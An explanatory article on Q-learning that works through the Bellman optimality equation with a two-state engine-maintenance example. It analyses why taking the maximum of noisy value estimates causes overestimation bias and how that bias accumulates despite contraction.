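# The maximum in Q-learning: overestimation, instability, and smoothing the Bellman optimality equation

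## Q-learning and the Bellman optimality equation

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called an agent, observes its situation, takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and arrives in a new situation. Its task is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 PhD thesis at Cambridge, is one of the oldest methods for this task and still one of the most widely used. It estimates how good each action is in each situation and corrects these estimates as the agent gains experience.

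Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's value using the maximum of its estimates for the state the action led to. This would be harmless if the estimates were exact, but during learning they never are, and the maximum then causes two problems: values that are too high on average, and learning that fails to settle. Most remedies either add a second set of estimates or replace the maximum with a smooth function.

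### A machine with two states

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. The process also has a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a future reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 in every period forever has a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

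Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, uses an example small enough to check by hand. A maintenance manager has a bus engine that is either good or worn, and decides each period whether to keep or replace it. The discount factor is γ = 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Optimal Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | keep | 1 | good or worn, 50% each | 5.34 |
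| good | replace | −0.5 | good | 4.31 |
| worn | keep | 0.2 | worn | 4.08 |
| worn | replace | −0.5 | good | 4.31 |

A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state, possibly at random. The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the total discounted reward that an agent following the policy collects on average from that state onwards. If a manager never replaces the engine, it eventually wears out and then earns 0.2 a period forever, so the worn state is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2 and the good state is worth about 3.45. The best policy is to keep a good engine and replace a worn one. Its values, 5.34 from the good state and 4.31 from the worn state, are the optimal state values, V∗.

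A Q-value depends on the first action as well as the state. Q∗(s, a), in the last column of the table, is the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal value of a state is the larger of its two Q-values, and the best action is the one with that Q-value. The two Q-values are close for a worn engine, 4.31 against 4.08, but not for a good one.

### Why optimal values satisfy an equation

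Defined this way, a value is an average over infinitely long futures, which looks hopeless to compute. Richard Bellman's work of the 1950s supplied the way around this. Whatever the first action turns out to be, the rest of an optimal plan must itself be optimal from the state where that action leads. So the value of a state can be written in terms of the values one step later:

V∗(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) ]

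The same equation for Q-values is

Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′)

These are the two forms of the Bellman optimality equation. The two sides of the first form must be equal at every state. If the left side were smaller, the agent could collect more than the optimal value by taking the action that attains the maximum and acting optimally from there, which is a contradiction. If the left side were larger, the optimal value would be more than the agent could collect with any first action followed by the best possible continuation, which is also impossible.

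The values in the table satisfy the Bellman optimality equation. For example, keeping a good engine gives 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 5.34 + 0.5 × 4.31) = 5.34. The values of the never-replace policy do not satisfy it. Under that policy the worn state has a value of 2, but replacing the engine once and then following the policy gives −0.5 + 0.9 × 3.45, or about 2.61. The gap of 0.61 between the two sides of the equation is the Bellman residual at that state, and here it shows that replacing the worn engine is better than keeping it.

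The right-hand side of the second form defines the Bellman optimality operator, which takes any set of Q-values and returns a new set. Q∗ is a fixed point of this operator, meaning that the operator leaves it unchanged. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that Q∗ is also the only solution, because for γ below 1 the operator is a contraction, which shrinks the distance between any two sets of values.

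The maximum is outside the average over next states in the equation for V and inside it in the equation for Q. Learning from experience depends on this difference. An agent that does not know the transition probabilities cannot compute the average, but it can observe one reward and one next state. With the maximum inside the average, that single observation gives an unbiased sample of the right-hand side for the agent's current Q-values. Q also makes acting easier, because the agent can pick the action with the largest Q-value. With V alone, it would still need the transition probabilities to tell which action leads to a good next state.

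### The update, once by hand

Suppose the agent is in state s, takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in s′. Q-learning then changes one entry of its table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The target is r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). The term in brackets is the error, the difference between the target and the current estimate. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the error that each update corrects.

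Suppose that partway through learning, the engine table has estimates of 3.0 for keeping a good engine, 2.0 for replacing it, 2.5 for keeping a worn one and 2.0 for replacing it. The agent keeps a good engine, earns 1, and the engine wears out. The larger estimate in the worn state is 2.5, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25. The old estimate was 3.0, so the error is 0.25, and with α = 0.1 the new estimate is 3.025. Had the engine stayed good, the target would have been 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7. The two outcomes are equally likely, and their average, 3.475, is the value the Bellman operator returns for this entry. With a small step size, the differences between such samples average out over many updates.

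The 2.5 was a guess below the true value of 4.08, and it belonged to the wrong action, since a worn engine should be replaced. Updating one estimate towards a target built from other estimates is called bootstrapping. It passes information about rewards back to earlier states, along with any errors in the estimates. Murphy traces this in a corridor of three cells with a reward of 1 for stepping off the far end, γ = 0.9 and a step size of 1. After the first episode only the last cell has a nonzero value, 1. The second episode gives the middle cell 0.9, and the third gives the first cell 0.81.

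Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates nevertheless converge to Q∗ with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes for each state-action pair must also sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, so they must shrink, but not too fast. A step size of 1/n at the nth visit meets both conditions. The proof also assumes a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, and Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations.

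### Learning about one policy from another

The convergence conditions do not require the agent to choose good actions while it learns. The target uses the action that looks best in s′, whether or not the agent then takes it. Q-learning therefore learns about the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the largest estimate, from data that another policy produced. This is called off-policy learning. In practice the other policy is often ε-greedy, which takes the greedy action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε, so that every action gets tried.

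SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, uses the action the agent actually takes next in its target, so it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its random moves. If the manager in the engine example decides every period by tossing a coin, Q-learning still converges to 5.34 for keeping a good engine, while SARSA converges to about 1.97, the correct value for someone who will go on tossing coins. Rawat describes a better-known example, in which an agent walks along a cliff and the shortest path follows the edge. Q-learning finds that path, though the agent sometimes falls off while exploring, and SARSA settles on a safer route further from the edge.

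So off-policy learning is not always desirable during training. Its great practical advantage is that it can use old data, including logs from a different system or from people. For example, Rawat cites a pricing project at the Chinese shopping site Tmall that first trained its Q-values on the recorded decisions of human pricing specialists.

### From tables to networks

The engine needs a table of four entries. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ legal positions, chess about 10⁴⁷ and Go about 10¹⁷¹, according to the estimates Rawat collects. No computer could store a table that large, and no agent could visit each entry once, let alone infinitely often. Function approximation replaces the table with a parameterised function Q(s, a; θ), such as a neural network with weights θ. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, learned by bootstrapping, though not by Q-learning, and reached expert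 level with a network of 198 inputs and a hidden layer of 80 units.

With a network, the update moves the weights θ in the direction that brings Q(s, a; θ) closer to the target. The network generalises, so what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states it has never seen. But raising the value of one action in one state also shifts values elsewhere, quite possibly in the next state, whose values are used to compute the target. The update can therefore move its own target, which Murphy describes as a network "chasing its own tail".

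The deep Q-network, or DQN, was the first well-known system to make the combination work on raw images. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih and colleagues (2013) applied it to 1980s video games, with the screen pixels as the state and the joystick moves as the actions. According to Rawat, the 2015 version played 49 games with the same architecture and settings, and beat the human benchmark on 29 of them. It could not master games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge. DQN is now outdated as a game player, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, reports success on a set of 57 Atari games by 2020. But DQN remains the standard test bed for research on the maximum, and two of its components matter for what follows.

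The first is the replay buffer, a large memory where DQN stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state). DQN trains on small random batches from this buffer, so each transition can be used many times, and the transitions in a batch are far less correlated than consecutive frames of one game. This only works because Q-learning is off-policy, since most of the stored data comes from older versions of the policy.

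The second component is the target network, a copy of the value network with its own weights θ⁻. DQN computes its targets from the copy and holds the copy fixed while it trains the main network to reduce the average of

[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) ]²

DQN periodically overwrites θ⁻ with the current θ, about every 2,500 training updates according to figures in *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025). Between copies the targets stay fixed, so learning becomes ordinary regression. That is also why Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, found target networks attractive for theory. Some later systems instead make θ⁻ a slow moving average of θ. In both cases the targets still move, though later and more gradually, and they still contain a maximum over estimates.

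### Two jobs for one maximum

That maximum does two things at once, which the usual notation hides. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, bring them apart by writing the target as

r + γ Q(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′, a′))

where argmax stands for the action with the largest estimate. The inner Q chooses an action in the next state, and the outer Q says what that action is worth. In Q-learning both are the same set of numbers. DQN changes nothing in this respect, because its target network does both jobs.

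Watkins and Dayan described the maximum as "the best the agent thinks it can do" from the next state. In the worked update, the agent chose to keep the worn engine because that action had the largest estimate, 2.5, and then used the same estimate to value the choice. This leads to overestimation, because an estimate that is too high by accident is more likely to be the largest, and when it is, it goes into the target unchecked.

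The instability has more to do with which action has the largest estimate. As the estimates change, the maximum changes gradually, but the action that attains it can switch abruptly. The true values of the two actions for a worn engine differ by only 0.23, so errors of 0.12 in opposite directions are enough to reverse the choice. After the switch, every target for a transition into the worn state uses the other action's estimate, and the agent takes that action in the worn state whenever it acts greedily.

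## Why the largest of several noisy estimates is too high

Consider a single maximum, before any repeated updating. A worn engine has true Q-values of 4.31 for replacing it and 4.08 for keeping it. Suppose each estimate is off by 0.5, upwards or downwards with equal probability, and the two errors are independent. Each estimate is then right on average, but the larger of the two is not:

| Error for replacing | Error for keeping | Larger estimate |
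|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.5 | 4.81 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 4.81 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 4.58 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.81 |

The last column averages 4.50, which is 0.19 above the true maximum of 4.31. All of the excess comes from the third row, where the estimate for replacing drops to 3.81 but the maximum is 4.58, the estimate for keeping. When the best action is underestimated, another action's higher estimate can take its place in the maximum, as it does here, whereas an overestimate of the best action always pushes the maximum above its true value.

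The same holds for any number of actions. Write q(a) for the true values in the next state and ε(a) for the errors, each with mean zero. Then

E[ maxₐ (q(a) + ε(a)) ] ≥ maxₐ E[ q(a) + ε(a) ] = maxₐ q(a)

The first step follows from Jensen's inequality, because the maximum is a convex function and the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average input. The result can also be shown without the formula. The largest estimate is never below the estimate for the truly best action, which is right on average. So the largest estimate is never too low on average, and it is too high on average whenever another action's estimate has some chance of exceeding the best action's. The overestimation bias is exactly the average amount by which the largest estimate exceeds the best action's estimate. In the table, the largest estimate exceeds it by 0.77 in one row out of four.

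Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022) explain in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* that Q-learning estimates the expected maximum when it should estimate the maximum expected value. They trace this distinction to work on order statistics from 1961.

Noise alone is not enough to cause the bias. In *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025) added zero-mean Gaussian noise to the next state's Q-values in a very small environment. The estimates settled above the optimal values when the target used the maximum, but the same noise made little difference when the target was SARSA-style, averaging the next Q-values over the policy's actions.

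The effect also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described it in decision analysis. A firm that estimates the value of several projects and chooses the one with the highest estimate should expect that project to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, compares the highest estimate to a student's best grade in n exams, which is a poor guide to the grade in the next exam.

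*Cross Learning in Deep Q-Networks* (Wang and Vinel, 2020) cites a theorem that no unbiased estimator exists for the largest of several unknown means, so a better formula cannot remove the problem altogether. The double estimators described in a later section, for example, tend to underestimate the largest mean.

### How the bias grows with the number of actions

The bias is easiest to calculate when all n actions have the same true value, because it then equals the average of the largest error. Let the errors be independent and Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For two actions, the larger error is the mean of the two errors plus half the distance between them. The mean is zero on average, and half the distance averages σ/√π, or 0.56σ. For larger n, the average can be computed numerically. Ben-Haim reproduces Smith and Winkler's values, which are 0.85σ for three actions, 1.03σ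 for four and 1.54σ for ten. For a hundred actions, the bias is 2.51σ. Going from two actions to ten therefore adds about as much bias as going from ten to a hundred.

An upper bound makes this slow growth explicit:

bias ≤ σ √(2 ln n)

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*, give a short proof. Let M be the largest error and t any positive number. Jensen's inequality, this time for the exponential function, gives exp(t E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)]. The exponential of the largest error is one of n positive terms, so it is at most the sum of all n. For a Gaussian error each term averages exp(t²σ²/2). Hence

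exp(t E[M]) ≤ n exp(t²σ²/2)

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln n)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln n). Li and colleagues assume independent errors, but the proof holds without independence. The bound also holds when the true values differ, because the largest estimate cannot exceed the largest true value plus the largest error.

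The bound is loose for small n (2.15σ for ten actions, against an actual 1.54σ) and gets relatively tighter as n grows. Li and colleagues apply it to teams of agents that learn to cooperate, where n is the number of joint actions. A joint action specifies one action for every agent, so a team of N agents with k actions each has kᴺ joint actions. Since ln kᴺ = N ln k, the bound becomes σ√(2N ln k), which grows as √N. A team of five agents with ten actions each has 100,000 joint actions, and the bound rises from 2.15σ for one agent to 4.80σ for the team.

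Nobody stores 100,000 separate joint estimates with 100,000 separate errors. The methods that Li and colleagues set out to improve build the joint value from one value function per agent. In the simplest case the joint value is a sum, so the team's largest estimate is the sum of the agents' largest estimates, and the bias is N times that of one agent. The standard deviation of the joint error is √N times that of one agent, so the bias still grows as √N relative to the joint error. For five agents with ten equally good actions each, the bias is 3.44σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the joint error. This is below the bound but more than twice the single-agent figure. At least for sums, the growth rate therefore does not depend on assuming a separate error for each joint estimate.

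### Uniform errors and the 1993 result

Thrun and Schwartz (1993) made the first calculation of this kind for Q-learning in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. They again took n actions with the same true value, and assumed that a function approximator adds an independent error to each Q-value, drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε].

Rescale each error to y = (error + ε)/2ε, which is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of n such numbers is below a given y only if all of them are, which has probability yⁿ. Its density is therefore n yⁿ⁻¹, and its average is

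∫₀¹ y · n yⁿ⁻¹ dy = n/(n + 1)

Undoing the rescaling gives 2ε · n/(n + 1) − ε = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1). The target multiplies the maximum by γ, so a single Q-learning target is too high on average by

γ ε (n − 1)/(n + 1)

With five actions, errors of up to 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the overestimate is 0.06. Unlike in the Gaussian case, it levels off as n grows, because no error can exceed ε.

Thrun and Schwartz note that this is the highest the average can be under their assumptions. The bias is zero if the best action is so far ahead that its error interval does not overlap with any other. They expected the bias to be near its maximum in fine-grained navigation, where several movements lead to about equally good places. They expected it to be closer to zero in games, since usually only a few moves are good.

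### When one action is better than the others

Gaussian errors have no such sharp cut-off, but the bias still shrinks quickly once the gap between actions exceeds the noise. Take two actions whose true values differ by Δ. The worse action's estimate minus the better one's is Gaussian with mean −Δ and standard deviation s = σ√2. The bias is the average of this difference when it is positive, counting it as zero otherwise, and that works out as

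bias = s φ(Δ/s) − Δ Φ(−Δ/s)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. With σ = 1, the bias is 0.56 at Δ = 0, 0.20 at Δ = 1 and 0.05 at Δ = 2.

In the engine example, the gap is 0.23 for a worn engine, and Rawat calculates a bias of 0.18 when σ = 0.5 but only 0.003 when σ = 0.1. For a good engine, the gap is 1.03, and the same formula gives a bias of only 0.02 when σ = 0.5.

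The unevenness of this bias matters more than its size. As van Hasselt and colleagues note, if all values were too high by the same amount, the ranking of the actions, and so the policy, would not change. Here the two states have different biases, and the actions lead to different states. Keeping a worn engine leads back to the worn state, so its target is too high by 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.16 on average. Replacing it leads to the good state, and that target is too high by only 0.02. One round of updates from noisy but unbiased estimates thus cuts the average advantage of replacing from 0.23 to about 0.09. The bias favours keeping the engine, which is the wrong action, because keeping it leads to the state where the two actions have similar values.

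Numbers from the decision-analysis literature measure something slightly different. Smith and Winkler's "expected disappointment" is the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds that option's true value, whereas the overestimation bias is measured against the true value of the best option. The two are equal when all options are equally good. Otherwise disappointment is larger, because the decision maker sometimes picks an inferior option.

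The 2006 article reported a disappointment of 0.22 for three options with true values −1, 0 and 1 and unit noise. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this to 0.54 after a reader led them to an error in their simulation. The original figure happens to equal the overestimation bias for the same three options.

### A lower bound without independence

The averages so far were calculated for independent errors. In a neural network, the estimates for different actions share most of their weights, so their errors are presumably not independent. Thrun and Schwartz acknowledged this problem in a footnote but did not resolve it.

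A two-option example from Smith and Winkler, which Ben-Haim also reproduces, shows how correlation between the errors changes the bias. Both options have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the maximum is too high 75% of the time, so it is biased upwards. If the errors are always equal, the maximum is too high only half the time and there is no bias. If they are always opposite, the maximum is always too high and the bias is at its largest. For two equally good actions with Gaussian errors and correlation ρ, the bias is σ√((1 − ρ)/π), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 0.56σ for independent errors to 0.40σ.

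What matters is therefore how the errors differ between actions. Van Hasselt and colleagues turned this into a theorem that assumes neither independence nor any particular distribution. Suppose that all n actions have the same true value V∗, that the errors in a given set of estimates sum to zero, and that their mean square is C, which is greater than zero. Then

maxₐ Q(s, a) ≥ V∗ + √(C/(n − 1))

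This bound holds for every set of estimates that meets the conditions, not just on average. The proof uses the largest error, M. Because the errors sum to zero, none can be below −(n − 1)M. So for each error e, both M − e and e + (n − 1)M are at least zero, and so is their product. Adding the n products cancels the terms linear in e and leaves n(n − 1)M² − nC ≥ 0, so M is at least √(C/(n − 1)).

The bound falls as the number of actions rises because the positive errors can be spread more thinly. Only one arrangement of errors attains it, in which all estimates but one are slightly too high, by √(C/(n − 1)), and the remaining one is far too low. With ten actions and C = 1, nine estimates are too high by 0.33 and one is too low by 3. Errors rarely fall into this pattern by chance. When errors are independent, each additional action adds another opportunity for a large one, so the bias typically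 grows. Van Hasselt and colleagues simulated independent standard normal errors and found that the bias rose with the number of actions.

The next table compares the four quantities when the actions are equally good. The errors have standard deviation 1 in the first three result columns and mean square 1 in the last.

| Actions | Average bias, Gaussian errors | Average bias, uniform errors | Upper bound on the average, Gaussian errors | Minimum when errors sum to zero |
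|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.42 | 2.15 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.70 | 3.03 | 0.10 |

With two actions, the minimum overestimation for errors that sum to zero is above both averages for independent errors. This is because two errors that sum to zero always have opposite signs, whereas independent errors often share a sign. The shape of the error distribution hardly matters with two actions but matters a good deal with a hundred, because the maximum then depends on rare large errors.

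### Where the errors come from

Randomness in the environment is the most obvious source of noise. If an agent estimates an action's value by averaging T random rewards, the error has standard deviation σ/√T, where σ is now the standard deviation of a single reward. If σ = 1 and the agent has tried each of ten equally good actions 25 times, each average has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the largest is about 0.31 too high. Halving that bias takes four times as much data. *ADDQ* (2025) analyzes Q-learning with the same Gaussian model of averaged rewards and concludes that high-variance rewards are more troublesome.

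Wagenbach and Sabatelli tested the role of rewards on a three-by-three grid where each step before the goal yields −12 or +10. Ordinary Q-learning overestimated the value of the starting state by 14.4, partly because errors accumulated over many updates. When they replaced the raw reward in the target with a running average, the estimate was 1.4 too low.

Random transitions have a similar effect. In the earlier worked update, the target for keeping a good engine was 3.25 or 3.7 depending on whether the engine wore out, so the estimate depends on which outcomes the agent happens to have seen. Omura and colleagues add that training a network with gradient steps on random batches also leaves noise in its Q-values.

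More data reduces all of these errors, but not necessarily those of the function approximator. An approximator that is too inflexible cannot represent the true values even where it has seen them, and a very flexible one can match the data closely and still be badly wrong between data points.

Van Hasselt and colleagues showed that approximation can cause overestimation even without noise. In their example, the state s is a number between −6 and 6, and all ten actions have the same true value in each state, which is sin(s) in one version and 2 exp(−s²) in another. For each action, they fitted a polynomial to the exact true values at the whole-number states, leaving out two neighbouring states. They left out −5 and −4 for the first action, −4 and −3 for the second, and so on, and the ten fitted curves differ only because of these omissions.

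With polynomials of degree 6, the largest of the ten curves was above the true function almost everywhere, for both functions. These polynomials were too inflexible to match even the states they had been fitted to. Polynomials of degree 9, also tried on the second function, were flexible enough to fit the sampled values, but they had larger errors between the sampled states, and the overestimation increased.

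This demonstration involves no randomness, so Jensen's inequality for random errors does not directly apply. The lower bound is more relevant because it concerns one fixed set of estimates. If the ten curves disagree at some state and their errors there cancel out, the largest must be too high. The errors do not cancel exactly at every state, which is consistent with the result being "almost everywhere". Since the overestimation arises here without randomness, a deterministic environment does not prevent it, and the Atari games that made DQN well known are deterministic.

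### Deliberate optimism is something else

Overestimates also have a well-established use in reinforcement learning. Under the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, the agent adds a bonus to the value of states or actions it knows little about. This leads it to try them, and the bonus shrinks as it learns what they are worth.

The bias of the maximum favours some states over others regardless of whether the agent has anything useful to learn there. Its size depends on the number of actions in the next state, how close their values are and how much their errors differ. With unit noise, a state with ten equally good actions looks 1.54 better on average than a state of the same true value with only one action. The bias also appears only after an update, in a value that the agent then treats as knowledge. Van Hasselt and colleagues call this "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty".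 They credit Thrun and Schwartz with observing that, unlike deliberate optimism, it can hinder learning an optimal policy.

Overestimation can incidentally help an agent explore. Omura and colleagues argue that an agent early in training is more likely to choose actions with inflated values and then correct the estimates when the results are worse than expected, so it tries a wider range of actions. Their method therefore accepts some overestimation. Its target starts close to the maximum and gradually moves to an average over the policy's actions, by which time exploration matters less. An agent can correct an overestimate this way only if it can take the action. One that learns only from a fixed set of recorded data cannot, so its overestimates don't help it explore.

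## What contraction guarantees and how the bias accumulates

Q-learning stores the result of each maximum and reuses it in later targets. Because the Bellman optimality operator is a contraction, repeated updates shrink the initial errors in the table. But if every new maximum is too high, each update also adds error, and the total can grow to many times the error of a single maximum.

### Why the Bellman optimality operator is a contraction

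Take two sets of estimates, q and q′, for the same actions. Their maxima differ by no more than the estimates themselves do:

|maxₐ q(a) − maxₐ q′(a)| ≤ maxₐ |q(a) − q′(a)|

Let d be the right-hand side, and let b be the action with the largest q. Then q′(b) is at least q(b) − d, so the maximum of q′ is at least the maximum of q minus d. Exchanging q and q′ gives the other direction. The maximum is therefore a non-expansion, meaning that its outputs never differ by more than the largest difference between its inputs. For the worn engine, the half-learned estimates of 2.5 and 2.0 differ from the true values of 4.08 and 4.31 by up to 2.31, but the two maxima, 2.5 and 4.31, differ by only 1.81.

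Now let ‖Q − Q′‖ be the largest difference between two Q-tables over all states and actions, and apply the Bellman optimality operator T to both tables. The rewards cancel, which leaves

(TQ)(s, a) − (TQ′)(s, a) = γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − maxₐ′ Q′(s′, a′) ]

No bracket is larger in size than ‖Q − Q′‖, and neither is an average of brackets. Hence

‖TQ − TQ′‖ ≤ γ ‖Q − Q′‖

The discount factor provides all of the guaranteed shrinking in the distance between two Q-functions. The maximum and the average over next states only need to leave that distance no larger.

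In the half-learned engine table, the largest error is 2.34, for keeping a good engine. Applying the operator once reduces it to 2.11, exactly 0.9 times as much. But the guarantee covers only the largest error, and the estimate for keeping a worn engine gets slightly worse, falling from 2.50 to 2.45 when the true value is 4.08.

### What follows from the contraction

The operator has at most one fixed point. Applying it to two fixed points would leave the distance between them unchanged, but it must also multiply that distance by γ or less, so the distance is zero. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists. When the operator is applied repeatedly, each change to the table is at most γ times the previous one, so the tables converge to a limit, which is Q∗.

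Value iteration applies the operator repeatedly to any starting table when the transition probabilities are known. After k rounds, the largest error is at most γᵏ times its initial value. Reducing the largest error from D to ε therefore takes at most ln(D/ε)/(1 − γ) rounds, however many states and actions there are (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). An engine table that starts at zero is within 0.01 of the true values after at most 63 rounds. With γ = 0.99, the same proportional improvement could take 629 rounds. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon, appears in almost every result below.

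The contraction also turns the Bellman residual into a bound on the error. By the triangle inequality, ‖Q − Q∗‖ is at most ‖Q − TQ‖ + ‖TQ − TQ∗‖, and the last term is at most γ‖Q − Q∗‖. Rearranging gives

‖Q − Q∗‖ ≤ ‖Q − TQ‖ / (1 − γ)

The same holds for state values. The never-replace policy's largest residual was 0.61, so its values can be at most 6.1 below the optimal ones, and the actual largest gap is 2.31.

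Finally, accurate Q-values give a good policy. Suppose that every entry of Q is within ε of Q∗. In some state, let a∗ be an optimal action and b the action with the largest estimate. Then

V∗(s) = Q∗(s, a∗) ≤ Q(s, a∗) + ε ≤ Q(s, b) + ε ≤ Q∗(s, b) + 2ε

So taking b once and acting optimally afterwards loses at most 2ε. The greedy policy can lose that much at every step, and the discounted losses add up to at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Thrun and Schwartz credit Singh and Yee with worst-case bounds of this kind in 1993.

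This bound can be exact, as in the engine example. If the errors in the two action values for a worn engine have opposite signs and slightly exceed 0.1155, half the gap between those values, the greedy policy keeps the worn engine forever. It then loses 0.231 per period, or 2.31 in total, which equals the bound of 2 × 0.1155 / (1 − 0.9).

### Why the bias fades in a table

Q-learning cannot apply the operator exactly, because each update uses a single sampled next state. In a table, the estimates still converge under Watkins and Dayan's conditions: bounded rewards, infinitely many visits to every state-action pair, and step sizes that shrink, but not too fast. Each estimate then averages over more and more samples, so its noise shrinks, and so does the overestimation from each maximum. The contraction removes the bias from earlier maxima, so the bias eventually disappears.

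While the bias lasts, it is upward, provided the initial errors are zero on average. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (Lee, Hu and He, 2021) compares Q-learning with an imaginary method that has the same noise but uses the estimate for the truly optimal action in place of the maximum. The imaginary method is linear, so its average error stays zero. Its estimates never exceed those of Q-learning, because the maximum is at least as large as the estimate for the optimal action. The expected error of Q-learning is therefore never negative from such a start. A table of zeros in a problem with positive rewards, however, starts out too low and may stay too low for some time.

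An example from Sutton and Barto's textbook shows the bias in tabular Q-learning. The agent starts in state A. Moving right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Moving left also gives a reward of 0 and leads to state B, where each of many actions ends the episode with a random reward of mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. Moving left is therefore a mistake, but in their simulation Q-learning at first moves left much more often than right.

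The figures from the previous section show why. If B has ten actions and the agent has tried each 25 times, the largest of the ten averages is about 0.31 too high, so B appears to be worth +0.21. The bias drops below 0.1 only after the agent has tried each action about 237 times, which requires about 2,370 visits to B, a state it should avoid.

With a constant step size, which is common in practice, the bias may never disappear. At α = 0.1, each estimate remains about as noisy as an average of 19 rewards. If the agent keeps trying the ten actions equally often, B will continue to appear to be worth about +0.25.

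*Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (Zhang and Xie, 2024) analyses this case in general, for data from a single long run of experience. It shows that the estimates settle into a stationary distribution whose mean differs from Q∗ by an amount proportional to α, plus smaller terms. Averaging the estimates over time removes the random variation but not this difference. Combining runs with different step sizes can reduce it. For example, subtracting the average at 2α from twice the average at α cancels the term proportional to α.

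This lasting error differs from the overestimation bias. Zhang and Xie assume a unique best action in every state, so close to Q∗ the maximum almost always picks that action and the update is nearly linear. They prove that the departures from linearity matter only at higher order in α. Where actions tie, as in state B, the bias of the maximum is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. The variance of the noise is roughly proportional to α, so this bias should shrink only like √α.

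Shrinking the step size too quickly can make an overestimate permanent in practice, even if it is temporary in theory. Suppose that all entries are too high by the same amount and there is no further noise. With a step size of 1/n, which meets Watkins and Dayan's conditions, the nth round of updates multiplies the error by 1 − (1 − γ)/n. After n rounds, a fraction of about n^−(1−γ) remains. At γ = 0.99, halving the error takes around 10³⁰ rounds. With a step size of 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n), the remaining fraction is 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n), and halving the error takes 100 rounds.

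### When every maximum is too high

The excess of each maximum may also fail to shrink, for instance because a function approximator cannot represent the true values. Suppose that every maximum, in every state, is too high by c on average. Starting from the true values, one round of updates makes every Q-value too high by γc. In the next round the maxima are too high by γc + c, so the Q-values are too high by γ²c + γc, and so on. The bias b stops growing when another round leaves it unchanged:

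b = γ(b + c), so b = γc / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.1, the final bias is 9.9. Ten equally good actions with independent Gaussian errors produce c = 0.1 when the errors have a standard deviation of only 0.065, so the final bias is about 150 times that standard deviation. With the same c, the final bias would be 0.9 at γ = 0.9 and 99.9 at γ = 0.999.

Contraction does not prevent this bias from accumulating. Adding the constant γc to every target gives an operator that is still a contraction with the same factor γ, so the values converge just as reliably, but to the wrong fixed point. Their error is γc/(1 − γ), the largest the residual bound allows.

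The bias builds up gradually. After k rounds it has reached a fraction 1 − γᵏ of its final size, so at γ = 0.99 it takes 69 rounds to get halfway. In a DQN that copies its target network every 2,500 updates, a round corresponds roughly to one copy, provided the network has time to fit its targets between copies. Half the bias would then take about 170,000 updates to appear.

### Uniform and uneven bias

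A uniform bias leaves the policy unchanged, even once it has grown to 9.9. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) discusses economic models of people's choices in which every option carries a random shock to its payoff. The same calculation applies there. If the shocks have mean μ instead of zero, every value shifts by γμ/(1 − γ), and the predicted choices stay the same.

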